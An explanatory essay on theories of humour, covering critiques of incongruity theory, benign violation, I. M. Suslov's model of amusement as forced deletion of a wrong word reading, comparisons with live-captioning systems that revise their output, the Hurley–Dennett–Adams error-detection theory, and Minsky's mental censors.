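Kao and colleagues' model can be wrong about a particular pun, as it was about "on a role". Critics suspect that the general incongruity theory can never be shown to be wrong in this way. Lippitt points out that theorists have applied the word to everything from contradiction to mere unsuitability. A schoolboy's statement that Abraham Lincoln was born in a log cabin which he built with his own hands is at one extreme, and a cartoon in which a pest exterminator describes his insects' hysteria and apathy as a psychologist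 might is at the other. If "incongruity" covers both, saying that humour depends on it isn't very informative. Greengross and Mankoff think Beattie's definition is so broad that no example could show that humour is possible without incongruity.

Roger Scruton gave the example of laughing at a character for being completely true to himself, when his action fits our idea of him perfectly. Lippitt replies that "just like old Ned" is funny only because Ned is so unlike other people. Lippitt is probably right about Ned, but his reply also shows why critics complain. When something matches one standard, a theorist can always look for another that it violates, and few things match every standard.

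People who agree that a joke contains an incongruity may disagree about which one matters. *Dissecting Incongruity* (Tong, 2026) describes incongruities as violations of common-sense knowledge and begins with a joke in which a snake walks into a bar and the bartender asks how the hell it did that. Tong counts two incongruities, since snakes can't walk and the bartender talks to this one as if it were a customer. A listener who knows the genre might add a third, since bartenders in these jokes don't normally remark on animals walking in. All three are reasonable, and the definition doesn't determine which of them people laugh at.

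The best answer to the charge is to specify in advance what will count as incongruity. Raskin does this only in part, because somebody still has to decide whether two scripts are opposite, and most pairs of situations are opposite in some respect. Kao and colleagues do it fully, but only for puns on words that sound alike.

### Incongruities that are not funny

Greengross and Mankoff give the example of coming home to find your house burned to ashes. The sight would clash sharply with what you expected, but hardly anyone would be amused. The Victorian philosopher Alexander Bain listed many incongruities that aren't funny, including an instrument out of tune, snow in May and a corpse at a feast. Lippitt answers that some items on the list could be funny in the right context. That is true, but it means that incongruity alone doesn't make them funny.

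Lippitt finds the same problem among jokes with a shared structure. Participants in a workshop at Indiana University compared several versions of one joke. In one, a woman tells a psychiatrist that she used to invent puzzles too hard for her to solve but now solves every one, and asks whether she is getting smarter or more stupid. In another, God tells a doctor that he used to make stones too heavy for him to lift but can no longer make one, and asks whether he is getting more or less omnipotent. The participants apparently liked God's version best. Lippitt gives no ratings, so this is weak evidence, but most readers will probably notice a difference. Lippitt suggests that subjects such as religion, sex and death create their own tension.

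The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the theory by distinguishing between defining amusement and explaining why particular things are funny. A philosopher can define amusement as pleasure in incongruity without explaining how to produce it. This is fair, but an engineer needs more than the definition, because nobody would recognise a sense of humour in a machine that was amused by burnt houses.

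Theorists have tried to repair the theory by adding a condition. Suls required that the incongruity be resolved, which explains why a baffling remark usually isn't funny. But the owner of the burnt house may learn that a neighbour's barbecue got out of hand, and this resolves the incongruity without making the fire funny. Resolution doesn't seem to be necessary either. Lippitt mentions Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", whose slithy toves never turn out to mean anything, and the riddle "What's the difference between a duck?", to which the answer is that one of its legs is both the same. Thomas Schultz would call these nonsense rather than humour, which protects the theory from such counterexamples but doesn't explain why people laugh at the riddle.

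Other theorists require a safe or playful setting. Søren Kierkegaard called the comic a "painless contradiction", one in which the person sees a way out. In 1936 the American writer Max Eastman treated humour as a form of play and argued that both need a disinterested attitude towards things we might otherwise take seriously. This accounts for the house, which could well be funny in a silent film. It also agrees with Mobley's view that we can't be amused by what we take to be a serious threat. But the historian Johan Huizinga objected that play in itself isn't comical for the players or the public. A chess player faced with an unexpected move is in no danger, but may just think about it. Snow in May is also harmless to somebody watching from a warm kitchen, but it seems odd rather than funny.

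In 2010 the psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed the theory of *benign violation*, which holds that people are amused when they see something as both a violation of how the world ought to be and harmless, at the same time. A violation may seem harmless because another norm permits it, because the person cares little about the norm it breaks, or because it is distant or hypothetical. None of these conditions holds for someone whose own house has burnt down, so the theory predicts that they won't be amused. The theory also explains why a story about a disaster can become funny years later. Resolution alone doesn't explain this, because people may have known the explanation of the disaster from the start.

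But "violation" can be applied almost as broadly as "incongruity". To include puns, McGraw and Warren have to count breaking a rule of language as a violation, so spelling mistakes count too. Harmless violations are also often dull. A pedestrian who crosses an empty road against a red light knows that this is against the rules and harmless, but normally has no urge to laugh. McGraw and Warren could reply that the pedestrian doesn't really feel that anything is wrong. They would then need to measure that feeling separately from the laughter, and to explain why it is pleasant to find something wrong and all right at once.

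## Suslov's model: amusement as the forced deletion of a wrong reading

I. M. Suslov's model describes how a brain chooses among the meanings of words as they arrive, and it identifies amusement with one way this choice can go wrong. The model is mostly about what happens to a listener between the set-up of a joke and the punchline. Kao and colleagues' measures can't describe this, because they score a finished sentence and ignore the order of its words.

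Buchanan (2007) writes in *Did you hear the one about the computer* that Suslov acted in his university's theatre as a student. The company had little time to write its plays, and he began to wonder whether jokes could be produced more or less automatically. He published two papers on the model in 1992 and a third in 1994. In 2007 he added a fourth, on how to train such a system, and posted all four online.

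### Choosing a meaning for every word

In Suslov's model, words enter the brain one after another. Each word evokes a set of possible meanings, which he calls images. "Chest", for example, can mean a box or a part of the body. Understanding a text means choosing one meaning for each word, and Suslov pictures each possible series of choices as a path.

The brain then needs a way to compare paths. In the simplest version it stores a number *p*ᵢⱼ for every pair of meanings, which is the probability that meaning *j* follows meaning *i* in sensible text. The probability of a path is the product of the numbers along it:

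P(path) = *p*ᵢⱼ × *p*ⱼₖ × *p*ₖₗ × …

The brain learns these numbers from a long text that gives the intended meaning of every word. Suslov also allows for versions in which the brain considers more than two meanings at a time, or follows the grammar of the sentence instead of the word order. He thinks the choice doesn't affect the rest of his argument.

A long text has too many paths to compare them all. If every word had three meanings, ten words would have 59,049 paths and twenty words about 3.5 billion. So the brain compares every path only over a short stretch of text and keeps the best few, a number Suslov calls *M*. It then moves along by one word, extends each surviving path in every possible way, and again keeps the best *M*. Programmers call this procedure beam search. *M* can vary, because the brain keeps as many paths as its working memory will hold.

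The surviving paths usually share the same reading of the earlier words and differ only in the latest ones. This processing is unconscious. Only the chosen part of a path reaches consciousness, as a thought.

### The deadline

Suslov puts an upper limit, τₘₐₓ, on how long the brain can delay before passing a reading of a word to consciousness. If the brain settles on one reading in time, it passes that one on. If time runs out, it passes on the reading that is most probable so far. Suslov says that in a computer program we would surely choose to wait until only one reading was left, but an animal can't safely wait that long. A man may see a dark shape that could be a bear or a bush, and he isn't aware of either while his brain deliberates.

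The brain keeps the rival readings in memory because it has room for them and later evidence may favour one of them. Usually the evidence confirms the reading already in consciousness, so the brain can drop the rivals, and the person has saved some time. But sometimes a rival becomes more probable, and the brain must immediately delete the reading it has accepted and replace it with the rival. Suslov calls this a "specific malfunction" and identifies it with the humorous effect.

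Suslov stresses that the malfunction was avoidable. The brain could wait longer before passing anything on, or it could drop the rivals as soon as it passed on the winner. But waiting delays the information, and dropping the rivals leaves part of the brain's capacity unused. Suslov thinks evolution found a compromise. People get eaten by the bear if the deadline is too long, and if it is too short they take every bush for a bear and never find food. With a good deadline, the malfunction is rare in everyday life, but people can cause it in one another by telling jokes.

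Suslov says that the biological function of a sense of humour is to get information into consciousness faster and to use the brain's resources better. But these benefits come from the deadline and from keeping the rival readings, and the humorous effect is a drawback of both. Suslov comes close to saying so when he writes that nature solves the problem "at the cost of psychological confusion".

### Uncle William's chest

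In Suslov's main example, a man says that his Uncle William has a new cedar chest. His friend is surprised, because William just had a wooden leg the last time he saw him.

Suslov gives no probabilities for this joke, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that after the first remark the listener's brain gives "box" a probability of 0.9 and "breast", Suslov's word for the other meaning, a probability of 0.1. "Leg" rarely comes up in talk about furniture but often comes up in talk about bodies. Let its probability be 0.02 if "chest" means a box and 0.6 if it means a breast. When the listener hears "leg", the brain multiplies:

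- Box: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018
- Breast: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.060

These add up to 0.078. Dividing each by the total gives about 0.23 for "box" and 0.77 for "breast". But the deadline has passed and "box" is already in consciousness, so the brain has to delete it.

"Box" began nine times as probable as "breast", so the later word had to favour "breast" by more than nine to one to reverse the order, and it favoured it by thirty to one. If the ratio had been only five to one, "box" would have remained more probable and the listener would have had nothing to correct.

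The order of the words matters too. The man could instead have said that William used to have just a wooden leg and now has a cedar chest. The final probabilities could be the same, but "breast" would be the more likely reading as soon as the listener heard "chest", and "box" would never reach consciousness. A measure that ignored word order would give both versions the same score, but Suslov's mechanism would produce the humorous effect only in the original. The reversed version seems weaker, though perhaps still slightly funny.

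### Too fast, too slow and already known

Suslov's second 1992 paper, posted later as *Computer Model of a "Sense of Humour". II. Realization in Neural Networks* (Suslov, 2007), distinguishes two delays. A reading enters consciousness after the first delay, and after the second the brain clears the relevant part of its memory and can no longer reinterpret the word. A joke works only if the decisive word arrives between these two moments.

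Suppose that "box" enters consciousness one second after the listener hears "chest", and that "breast" stays in memory for six seconds. These times are also invented.

| Telling | When "leg" arrives | What the listener's brain holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well timed | After 4 seconds | "Box" in consciousness, "breast" in memory | It must delete "box", which is the humorous effect |
| Too fast | After 0.8 seconds | Both readings in memory, neither in consciousness | "Breast" wins, and there is nothing to delete |
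| Too slow | After 8 seconds | "Box" in consciousness, "breast" gone | It has no second reading to switch to |
| Already known | After 4 seconds | "Breast", which the listener expected | "Box" never reached consciousness |

Suslov doesn't describe how the slow telling feels to the listener. Presumably "leg" puzzles the listener, who may work out the joke afterwards, as people do when somebody explains one.

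Timing is a problem for his explanation of the fast telling. "Leg" is the twelfth word after "chest", so at an ordinary speed of about three words a second it arrives after four seconds. If the deadline were one second, the friend would have to say all twelve words within that second, and even one second would be a long delay in becoming aware of a danger such as a bear. A hurried telling may well spoil this joke, but probably not in the way Suslov describes, unless the brain has a much longer deadline for language than for danger. The papers don't settle this, because he gives no value for τₘₐₓ. His explanation is more plausible for puns in which the decisive word comes almost at once.

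Suslov neatly explains why jokes go stale by saying that a person who knows a joke isn't tempted by the false reading. But this explanation may rule out too much. People do sometimes laugh at a favourite joke again, and on his account they would have to be misled again by a word whose meaning they remember.

Suslov also uses the deadline to explain why some people laugh more than others of equal intelligence. People with a long deadline should seldom laugh, because their brains usually settle on a reading before time runs out, while people with a short one should be amused even by things most people don't find funny. He supposes that alcohol shortens the deadline, which would explain why drunk people laugh so easily. If two people have the same deadline, the one with the larger working memory should be more easily amused, because their brain can keep rival readings for longer.

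Suslov offers no measurements to support these claims, but psychologists could test them. The bear example suggests one test. If the same deadline governs language and vision, people who laugh easily should also be quick to misidentify what they see.

### Confidence, doubt and Simonov's formula

Suslov believes that the other simple emotions are also reports on how unconscious processing is going. The brain's guesses are only probable, so it helps a person to know how far to trust them. Suslov uses two quantities for this: the probability of the path that reaches consciousness, *p*ₘₐₓ, and the probability of its strongest competitor, *p*꜀ₒₘₚ.

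If *p*ₘₐₓ is high, the person feels the pleasure of understanding. If it is low, the person feels annoyed, and if it is very low, the brain passes nothing to consciousness and the person doesn't understand at all. The person feels confident if the ratio *p*ₘₐₓ/*p*꜀ₒₘₚ, which compares the leading reading with its nearest competitor, is large, and doubtful if it is close to 1.

To connect these quantities with the strength of an emotion, Suslov borrows a formula from the Russian physiologist Pavel Simonov:

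*E* = *N*(*I* − *I*₀)

*E* is the strength of the emotion, *N* the strength of some need, *I*₀ the information the person thinks is necessary to satisfy the need, and *I* the information the person thinks they have. The emotion is positive if *I* is greater than *I*₀ and negative if it is less. For confidence, Suslov suggests using the ratio of the two probabilities as *I*.

If a listener to the cedar chest joke has a need for information of strength 1 and a comfortable ratio of 5, the ratio after the first remark is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so *E* = 1 × (9 − 5) = 4, and the listener is confident. After "leg", the new favourite is only about 3.3 times as probable as its rival, so *E* = 1 × (3.3 − 5) = −1.7, which is mild doubt.

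Simonov (1991), in *Thwarted Action and Need-Informational Theories of Emotions*, writes the formula as *E* = *fN*(*I*ₙ − *I*ₐ), where *I*ₙ is the information needed and *I*ₐ the information available. Suslov reversed the subtraction, so that a surplus of information gives a positive number. Simonov calls the formula "structural", and it is better evidence of which factors matter than of how to calculate an emotion. He cites a 1984 study by Price and Barrell, in which people imagined emotional episodes and rated how much they wanted something, how likely they thought they were to get it, and how strongly they felt. The three ratings were related, which Simonov took as confirmation of the formula. This result gives some support to the general idea but none to Suslov's choice of path probabilities.

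Confidence and doubt are perhaps the easiest emotions to imitate in this way, because any program that ranks interpretations can compare the best with the second best. The need is harder to imitate. Simonov had in mind needs such as hunger, belonging and curiosity. Suslov substitutes a need for information but doesn't explain what it would mean for a program to have one.

Suslov gives no corresponding formula for amusement. He argues by analogy that if confidence and doubt reflect the state of the processing, amusement probably reflects some special situation in it. The forced deletion either happens or doesn't, so the model gives a condition for finding something funny but no way to calculate how funny it is.

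### Jokes that turn on more than a word

Most jokes don't depend on two meanings of one word. *Can a Computer Laugh?* (Suslov, 2007), the online version of the 1994 paper, accounts for them by adding higher levels of processing. The first level turns words into meanings, and the next combines these into larger or more abstract ones. "Horns", "hoofs" and "tail" all call up "cow", which replaces them at the higher level. Each level sends its results to consciousness through its own channel, and the same malfunction can occur at any level.

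In one of Suslov's examples, taken from Freud, a horse dealer tells a customer that if he mounts this horse at four in the morning, he will be in Pittsburg by seven. The customer asks what he would do in Pittsburg at seven in the morning. The dealer's remark first seems to be praise for the horse's speed, and the customer then takes it as travel advice, though no word in it changes meaning.

A general judgement can change in the same way. A visitor asks whether this is where the Duke of Wellington spoke his famous words, and someone replies that it is, but that he never spoke them. The reply sounds sensible at first, then absurd.

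In about half of the jokes Suslov examined, he couldn't find a definite order in which one reading replaced the other. He calls this the *ambiguity scheme*. One example, which dates from the trial of the French army officer Alfred Dreyfus, is that a girl is like Dreyfus because the army does not believe in her innocence. The nearby words suggest that "innocence" means virginity, while the more distant mention of Dreyfus suggests that it means not being guilty.

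Suslov proposes that the lower level of processing compares neighbouring words and selects one reading, while the higher level uses words further back and selects the other. The reading from whichever level finishes first enters consciousness, and the other level then overturns it. Small accidents affect which level finishes first, so the order may change when a person reads the joke again.

This covers many more jokes, but it weakens the original claim that the brain deletes a *false* reading. Suslov says that each reading of an ambiguous joke is "correct" in a certain sense. That brings the account closer to Beattie's older idea that we are amused by two things that clash yet belong together.

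The joke about Uncle William has a similar difficulty. Listeners understand that William has a new box and that his nephew's friend has misunderstood, not that William has a wooden torso. "Box" was therefore the right reading of the first remark, and a listener who deleted it would miss the joke. Suslov could reply that the replacement happens at a higher level, where "one speaker has misunderstood the other" replaces "two people are discussing furniture". But a program would then need to keep track of what each speaker thinks, as Samsonovich's model does, even for the example that Suslov considered the simplest.

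To apply the model to clowns and caricatures, Suslov supposes that the brain switches repeatedly between what it sees and what is normal. He says that every deviation from the norm is comical in theory, but that in practice it must be strong and unusual. This criterion is as broad as the definitions of incongruity that critics complain about, and like them it wrongly counts snow in May as comical.

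Suslov extends the model to tickling. In his account, the brain tries to work out which part of the skin someone is touching, and the tickler's next move proves it wrong. That would explain why somebody else has to do the tickling. The "reading" here is a guess about a place on the body, so if Suslov is right, tickling and puns both amuse us by forcing the brain to delete a wrong guess.

### Why anyone should laugh

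Nothing so far explains why deleting a reading should make people shake and gasp. Suslov's answer comes from the neural-network version of the model, which uses a type of network that the American physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Each simplified neuron is either on or off, and the network tends to settle into one of its stored patterns, like a ball rolling downhill into one of several valleys.

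A word with several meanings has several valleys separated by low ridges. Random noise, which Suslov treats as a temperature, first carries the network over the ridges. As the noise dies down, the network settles in the deepest valley. A later word can change the depths, because its neurons are linked to those of the earlier word. For example, "leg" can make the valley for "breast" deeper than the one for "box".

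The network has three layers. The first receives signals from the senses, the second is the memory that settles into a valley, and the third has one neuron for each stored meaning. When the memory settles on a meaning, that meaning's neuron fires. Normally the neuron then sends back a signal that clears the memory, and falls silent. But when a joke makes the memory unstable again, the memory can't be cleared yet, because it still has to settle on the new meaning. The network needs an emergency way to silence the old meaning's neuron, so it connects the third layer to the motor cortex, which controls the muscles. The excitation goes there, the muscles contract, and the person laughs.

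*Can a Computer Laugh?* adds a reason for choosing the motor cortex. To delete a reading quickly, the brain needs a large resting region that can absorb the excitation. If it used a region involved in thinking, the overflow would cause what Suslov calls "parasitic thoughts".

This revives the relief theory, which Herbert Spencer published in *Macmillan's Magazine* in 1860 as *The Physiology of Laughter*. Spencer held that nervous excitement must have an outlet. He thought it could cause further thoughts and feelings, move the muscles, or affect organs such as the heart and stomach, and that if one outlet closed, more would go through the others.

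Spencer asks the reader to imagine watching two lovers reconcile on stage when a tame young goat wanders on and sniffs at them. The audience was ready for a flood of tender feeling, and the goat gives them much less to feel. The surplus excitement escapes through the muscles that excitement most often uses, first those around the mouth and then those for breathing. Very strong laughter reaches the arms and finally the back. Spencer thought this happened only with "descending incongruity", when the mind passes unexpectedly from something great to something small. In the incongruities on Bain's list, such as a corpse at a feast, he thought the new feeling was as large as the old one and used up the excitement, so they are not funny.

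Suslov rejects descending incongruity as a general explanation, since in his model the surplus comes from deleting a reading. He also says that readers should not take "nervous energy" seriously, and claims only that it looks as if the energy goes into the muscles. His reason is that a network like this has a well-defined energy only if the links between any two neurons are equally strong in both directions. Real neurons are unlikely to meet that condition, and his three-layer network as a whole doesn't meet it.

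Suslov does keep Spencer's explanation of why people sometimes fail to laugh. The excitation feeds fear instead if a bush suddenly turns out to be a bear, or pity if a man slips on a melon rind and hurts himself badly. This lets Suslov explain why the bear, his own illustration of the deadline, is not funny to anyone who has just noticed it. But he can also explain away almost any corrected mistake that produces no laughter by saying that another emotion absorbed the excitation, and he has no independent way to check.

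People often misread a sentence, notice the mistake and read on without any emotion. The psychologist Daniel Levine praised the model in Buchanan's article as the first real theoretical model of humour he had seen, but objected that not every phrase that tricks the mind into an error is funny.

Peter Latham, a neuroscientist at University College London, asked in the same article why a solution to an internal processing problem should involve a display that other people can see. Suslov answers this in his 1994 paper by supposing that early animals had the humorous effect but too little surplus excitation for their movements to be noticeable. As brains did more thinking, the discharge grew until the body needed an outlet that would not move the limbs or make the animal fall over. Laughter acquired a social role only later. The biologist David Sloan Wilson suggested to Buchanan that the emotional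 response may instead have evolved first for social life, as the play of other primates suggests, and that the brain may later have used it for language.

On Suslov's account, amusement can exist without laughter, and a silent computer could be amused. A digital computer can overwrite a stored value without sending surplus excitation elsewhere, so a programmer who wanted it to laugh would have to add the laughter for show.

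### The 2007 learning rule

To run the model, a machine has to know which meanings go together. In *How to realize "a sense of humour" in computers?* (2007), Suslov imagines an ideal language in which every word has exactly one meaning. If Latin were such a language, a list of Latin words would be a list of all the meanings. An English-Latin dictionary would give the possible meanings of each English word, and Latin books would provide the training text. Suslov argues that a real language such as German is close enough, since people mostly use words in their main sense. For example, an English-German dictionary separates the two meanings of "chest" into *Truhe* and *Brust*.

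The program reads the training text one sentence at a time. For every pair of meanings in a sentence, it adds 1 to a stored count, *A*ᵢⱼ. The score of a path is then the sum of the counts for all the pairs in it:

Score(path) = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ, for *i* ≠ *j*

Suslov deliberately ignores grammar. He says that computers of the time made many parsing errors and that children learn to talk without knowing any syntax. He prefers short training sentences because unrelated words are less likely to appear together in them. By his count, two ten-word sentences contain 200 pairs of words, while one twenty-word sentence contains 400. When a word has several unrelated main meanings, a human operator tells the program which one the writer intended, until the program has enough counts to choose by itself.

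The 1992 papers multiplied probabilities, whereas this rule adds counts, which can change the result. Suppose that in the training text "uncle" appears with "box" in 40 sentences and with "breast" in 10, while "leg" appears with "box" once and with "breast" 60 times. Before "leg", "box" scores 40 and "breast" 10. After it, the scores are 41 and 70, so "breast" correctly overtakes "box". But if the sentence also includes "cedar", which appears with "box" 50 times and never with "breast", the final scores are 91 and 70, "box" stays ahead, and the program misses the joke. Addition favours common meanings simply because their counts are larger. Suslov calls the rule preliminary and expects the details to take a long period of trial and error.

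### A program that nobody wrote, and machines that have a deadline

None of the four papers reports a working program or a joke that a machine processed. The 2007 paper ends with the hope that it contains enough for experiments to begin, and that computers may have a sense of humour "in the nearest future". Buchanan wrote in the same year that Suslov "hasn't yet made a computer that laughs". The model is therefore a design, and the evidence that it fits jokes is Suslov's own analysis of examples, many of them from Freud.

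In 1994 Suslov thought that teaching a computer to react to anything more complex than a play on one word looked "incredible at the present time". Current language models can interpret and explain jokes much more complicated than the one about the horse. Suslov had expected that developers would have to catalogue the images in an average human brain, but the models learned from huge quantities of text, which is closer in spirit to his 2007 rule. However, a program that receives a whole joke before it has to answer does not need to settle on the wrong reading halfway through, so it can process the joke well without the malfunction.

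Some machines do have a deadline, such as live translation systems, which have to show captions while the speaker is still talking, often before the end of a sentence has made its beginning clear. *How "Real" is Your Real-Time Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation System?* (2024) traces systems that revise displayed text back to 2016. A speech recogniser described in *Low Latency ASR for Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2020) displays its most probable guess at once and overwrites it later if necessary.

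*Re-Translation Strategies For Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation* (Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a German speaker is saying that new medicines could slow ovarian cancer. The German verb for "slow" comes last. Before it arrives, the English caption reads "New Medicines may be ovarian cancer". The system corrects it 0.7 seconds later. In tests on English talks translated into German, a basic version of the system erased 2.11 pieces of text, roughly words, for every one in the final translation.

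The researchers call this flicker and treat it as a defect. Their two remedies resemble the two ways Suslov said nature could have avoided the humorous effect. The first is to wait. When the system held back the last ten words of an unfinished sentence, erasures fell to 0.53, but the average lag behind the speaker rose from 4.13 to 5.98 seconds. The second is to keep more firmly to the first reading. When the researchers biased the system towards what it had already shown, erasures fell to 0.72 and the lag to 3.00 seconds, but the translations were slightly worse. Combining the bias with a shorter delay reduced erasures to 0.12 and left the lag almost unchanged.

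Speech recognition involves the same trade-off. In *Analyzing the Quality and Stability of a Streaming End-to-End On-Device Speech Recognizer* (2020), holding back uncertain words made the display steadier but raised the average delay from 1,243 to 1,474 milliseconds. In *ReSCUE* (2026), Ren, Li and colleagues use both caption remedies in a system that translates sign language live, and they also make a sentence final once its closing punctuation mark has remained stable. Zhao, a conference interpreter, complains in *The interpreter as developer* (2026) that everyday captions still keep revising themselves and so give an interpreter nothing stable to glance at.

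These systems support Suslov's view of the mechanism. A machine that must answer before it has enough evidence produces false readings and then has to delete them, and engineers can reduce the deletions by making it wait or stick to its first answer. But the systems count against the idea that the deletion *is* amusement. If it were, captioning software would be amused many times a minute. The match isn't perfect, because Arivazhagan and colleagues' system translates the sentence afresh each time instead of keeping the old rivals in memory, but it is hard to see why storing them would turn flicker into amusement.

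In Suslov's model, "consciousness" is only the place where results come out. In the neural network it is the layer with one neuron for each meaning, and the 2007 paper uses "the output of the processor" and "consciousness" interchangeably. Suslov could say that a caption appears on a screen while his false reading appears in consciousness, but in his model this would only mean that the reading appears at the output. The papers don't discuss whether an output channel could ever be conscious.

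Suslov also leaves pleasure out of the model because he considers it inessential. If laughter were unpleasant, he says, society would try to get rid of it by censoring and prosecuting witty people, though they would presumably still have a sense of humour. His treatment of the other emotions raises a problem for this view. He connects pleasure with processing that goes well and annoyance with processing that goes badly, and a joke works by making the processing go wrong. In the worked example the listener even ends up less confident than before, so the punchline ought to be mildly annoying.

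The papers don't explain why correcting this sort of mistake should be enjoyable when correcting most mistakes is not. Suslov could say that the listener enjoys finding the new reading, but that is the pleasure of understanding, which he has already explained without any forced deletion. Latham told Buchanan that many positive emotions might serve the function Suslov gives to humour, and that it wasn't clear why it should be humour.

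## Amusement as a reward for catching one's own mistake

Suslov left the pleasure of a joke out of his model because he thought it incidental. Hurley, Dennett and Adams (2011) made it central to theirs in *Inside Jokes*. They agree that people are amused when they discover they had accepted something false, but think the brain would hardly ever look for such mistakes if finding them weren't enjoyable.

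Matthew Hurley had the idea in 2004, after taking a psychology course on theories of humour at Tufts University. According to Amir's *In Memoriam* (2025), the philosopher Daniel Dennett at first turned the topic down as "Much too hard!" Dennett and Reginald Adams, the psychologist who had taught the course, later supervised Hurley's undergraduate thesis, and the three turned it into a book.

### Why a brain would need a bribe

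Like Suslov, Hurley and colleagues start from the idea that the brain has to guess before it has all the evidence. Most guesses are good enough, but an unnoticed mistake can spoil the next decision, and it may end up in long-term memory, where the brain will treat it as a fact. So the brain needs to check its guesses. But checking takes effort and uses the same mental resources as the thinking it protects, and a person nearly always has something more pressing to think about.

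Hurley and colleagues argue that amusement evolved as a reward for catching our own mistakes. As Dennett put it in Tufts Now's *Everyone's a Comedian* (2012), "the only way it gets done is if it's fun". A review of their book, published on a University of York website, compares amusement with the taste for sugar. Mistakes are funny to us because our ancestors needed to correct them, just as sugar tastes sweet because they needed the energy.

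This comparison also explains why a good joke is much funnier than an ordinary slip. Bryn Mawr College's *The Hurley Model of Humor* describes the biologist Niko Tinbergen's work on herring gull chicks, which beg for food by pecking at a red spot on a parent's beak. The chicks pecked harder at a suitably coloured knitting needle than at an accurate model of a gull's head. Biologists call the needle a supernormal stimulus. Cake is one for people who like sweet things. Dennett thinks jokes are another, because comedians have spent centuries devising mistakes that are unusually enjoyable to catch.

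### Emotions that drive thinking

This rests on a broader claim that emotions start, steer and stop all our thinking. Boredom makes it unpleasant to think about nothing, and curiosity keeps us working on something unexplained. Confusion is uncomfortable, so we try to get rid of it, and the pleasure of understanding rewards us when we succeed. Mapping Ignorance's *What are you laughing at?* compares these epistemic emotions to hunger, which makes us start and stop eating. The York review adds that some people whose brain damage has dulled their emotions can still reason but cannot make decisions, because they feel no urge to.

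Suslov had also connected confidence and doubt with the brain's handling of information, but in his model they only indicate to a person how well the processing is going. For Hurley and colleagues, epistemic emotions determine what gets processed next. Dennett called emotion "the control system of cognition", but said that cognitive scientists had tended to see it as an add-on.

Confusion deals with conflicts between beliefs we are aware of, while amusement deals with assumptions we didn't know we were making. Amusement feels different from surprise and understanding because each of these emotions has a different function. Hunger and thirst likewise have to feel different, or we wouldn't know whether to look for food or water. By the same reasoning, it matters only that amusement feels distinctive.

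### The five conditions

Hurley and colleagues use "mental space" to mean a region of working memory in which the mind builds and revises its current picture of a situation. A *committed* belief is one that the mind treats as true within that space and reasons from. Some committed beliefs are overt, meaning that the person has considered them. *Hee Hee=MC2*, David Guaspari's review in the Washington Examiner, gives the example of planning to hold a meeting in Fred's office in the belief that he is away, then finding him at his desk. The discovery is a nuisance and not a joke because the planner had thought about where Fred was. A covert belief enters the mental space without the person considering it.

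According to the theory, a person is amused when:

1. something is active in a mental space,
2. it entered that space covertly,
3. the person is committed to it,
4. it turns out to be false, because it loses to a conflicting belief, and
5. the discovery causes no strong negative emotion.

One example is a joke about two goldfish in their tank, in which one tells the other to man the guns while it drives. The words "goldfish" and "tank" lead the listener to picture an aquarium, which becomes active in the mental space. It enters covertly, because nobody mentioned an aquarium and the listener didn't weigh it against other kinds of tank. The listener is committed to it, and expects to hear about water or fish food. Guns and driving fit only a military vehicle, so the listener rejects the aquarium interpretation. The mistake harms nobody, and the listener is free to enjoy it.

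The second condition explains why saying an assumption aloud can ruin a joke. Guaspari discusses a scene proposed by Charlie Chaplin, in which a woman walks towards a banana peel, steps over it and falls down an open manhole. The audience assumes she will be safe if she avoids the peel. If someone says so aloud, the assumption becomes overt, and contradicting it is no longer funny.

It also explains timing differently from Suslov's model. Guaspari says a comedian with good timing gives the audience enough time to make the mistake but not enough to check it. If the pause is too long, listeners should already have noticed the second meaning on Guaspari's account, whereas in Suslov's model they should have forgotten it and find the punchline puzzling. A psychologist could compare the two explanations by telling a joke slowly and asking listeners which meanings they had in mind just before the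 end.

The five conditions cover only our own mistakes. The theory extends to other people's mistakes through what Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, our habit of treating things as having beliefs and aims. For example, an elderly driver's wife phones to warn him that a madman is driving the wrong way on his road, and he replies that there are hundreds of them. A listener who guesses the ending at once can still be amused by the driver's mistake. Spotting other people's false beliefs could have been useful, for instance when a companion was about to poke a hornets' nest, thinking it was dried mud. But the theory holds that laughing at oneself came first, which Dennett himself found surprising.

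### Could a robot have a sense of humour?

Hurley and colleagues end the book by asking whether we could make a robot with a sense of humour. In their theory, amusement is one of several emotions that control thinking, so adding a joke detector to an otherwise unemotional program would not be enough. The robot would have to make quick guesses and rely on some of them without checking them first. Something like boredom, curiosity and confusion would have to compete to direct its limited time, and amusement would have to be able to direct some of that time to checking its guesses.

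According to Mapping Ignorance, the theory also implies that there could be no intelligent aliens without humour, since any intelligent being would have to check its hidden assumptions and would have evolved some emotion to help. Guaspari thinks it "surely correct" that anything able to think in a recognisably human way must have a sense of humour.

That conclusion does not follow for machines, because an intelligent machine may need to check its assumptions without needing to enjoy it. The publisher's summary of the book says that natural selection "cannot just order the brain" to find and fix its mistakes, so it has to reward the brain for doing so. A programmer, however, can build the checking into the software. Database software checks new entries for consistency whenever its designer has programmed it to, without any reward.

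The best reply is probably that this works only when the designer knows in advance what to check. Someone thinking about an everyday situation makes too many assumptions to examine them all. A robot in the same position would have to weigh each check against other uses of its time, so it would need some measure of how much a check is worth. This is a good reason to give the robot a reward for finding mistakes, but an engineer might still call the reward a number and see no need to call it pleasure.

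### Minsky's censors

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had connected humour with faulty reasoning thirty years earlier. In *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*, Minsky (1980) observed that everyday reasoning is powerful but unreliable. A child may reason that ten is nearly eleven, that eleven is nearly twelve, and so on, and conclude that ten is nearly a hundred. Every step looks fine, and "nearly" is too useful an idea to give up, so the child has to learn separately not to repeat the step too many times. Minsky called the mental agents that enforce such lessons *censors*, after the ones Freud thought kept forbidden wishes out of consciousness. He guessed that a person might accumulate millions of them.

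The simplest censor would stop a bad thought after it had occurred. A better one would detect the states of mind that lead to the thought and divert the person before it occurs. To build such a censor, the mind has to remember what it was doing just before the mistake. Minsky imagined a "B-brain" that observes and adjusts an "A-brain", just as the A-brain observes and acts on the world. The B-brain needn't understand what the A-brain is thinking about, as long as it can detect when the A-brain is repeating itself.

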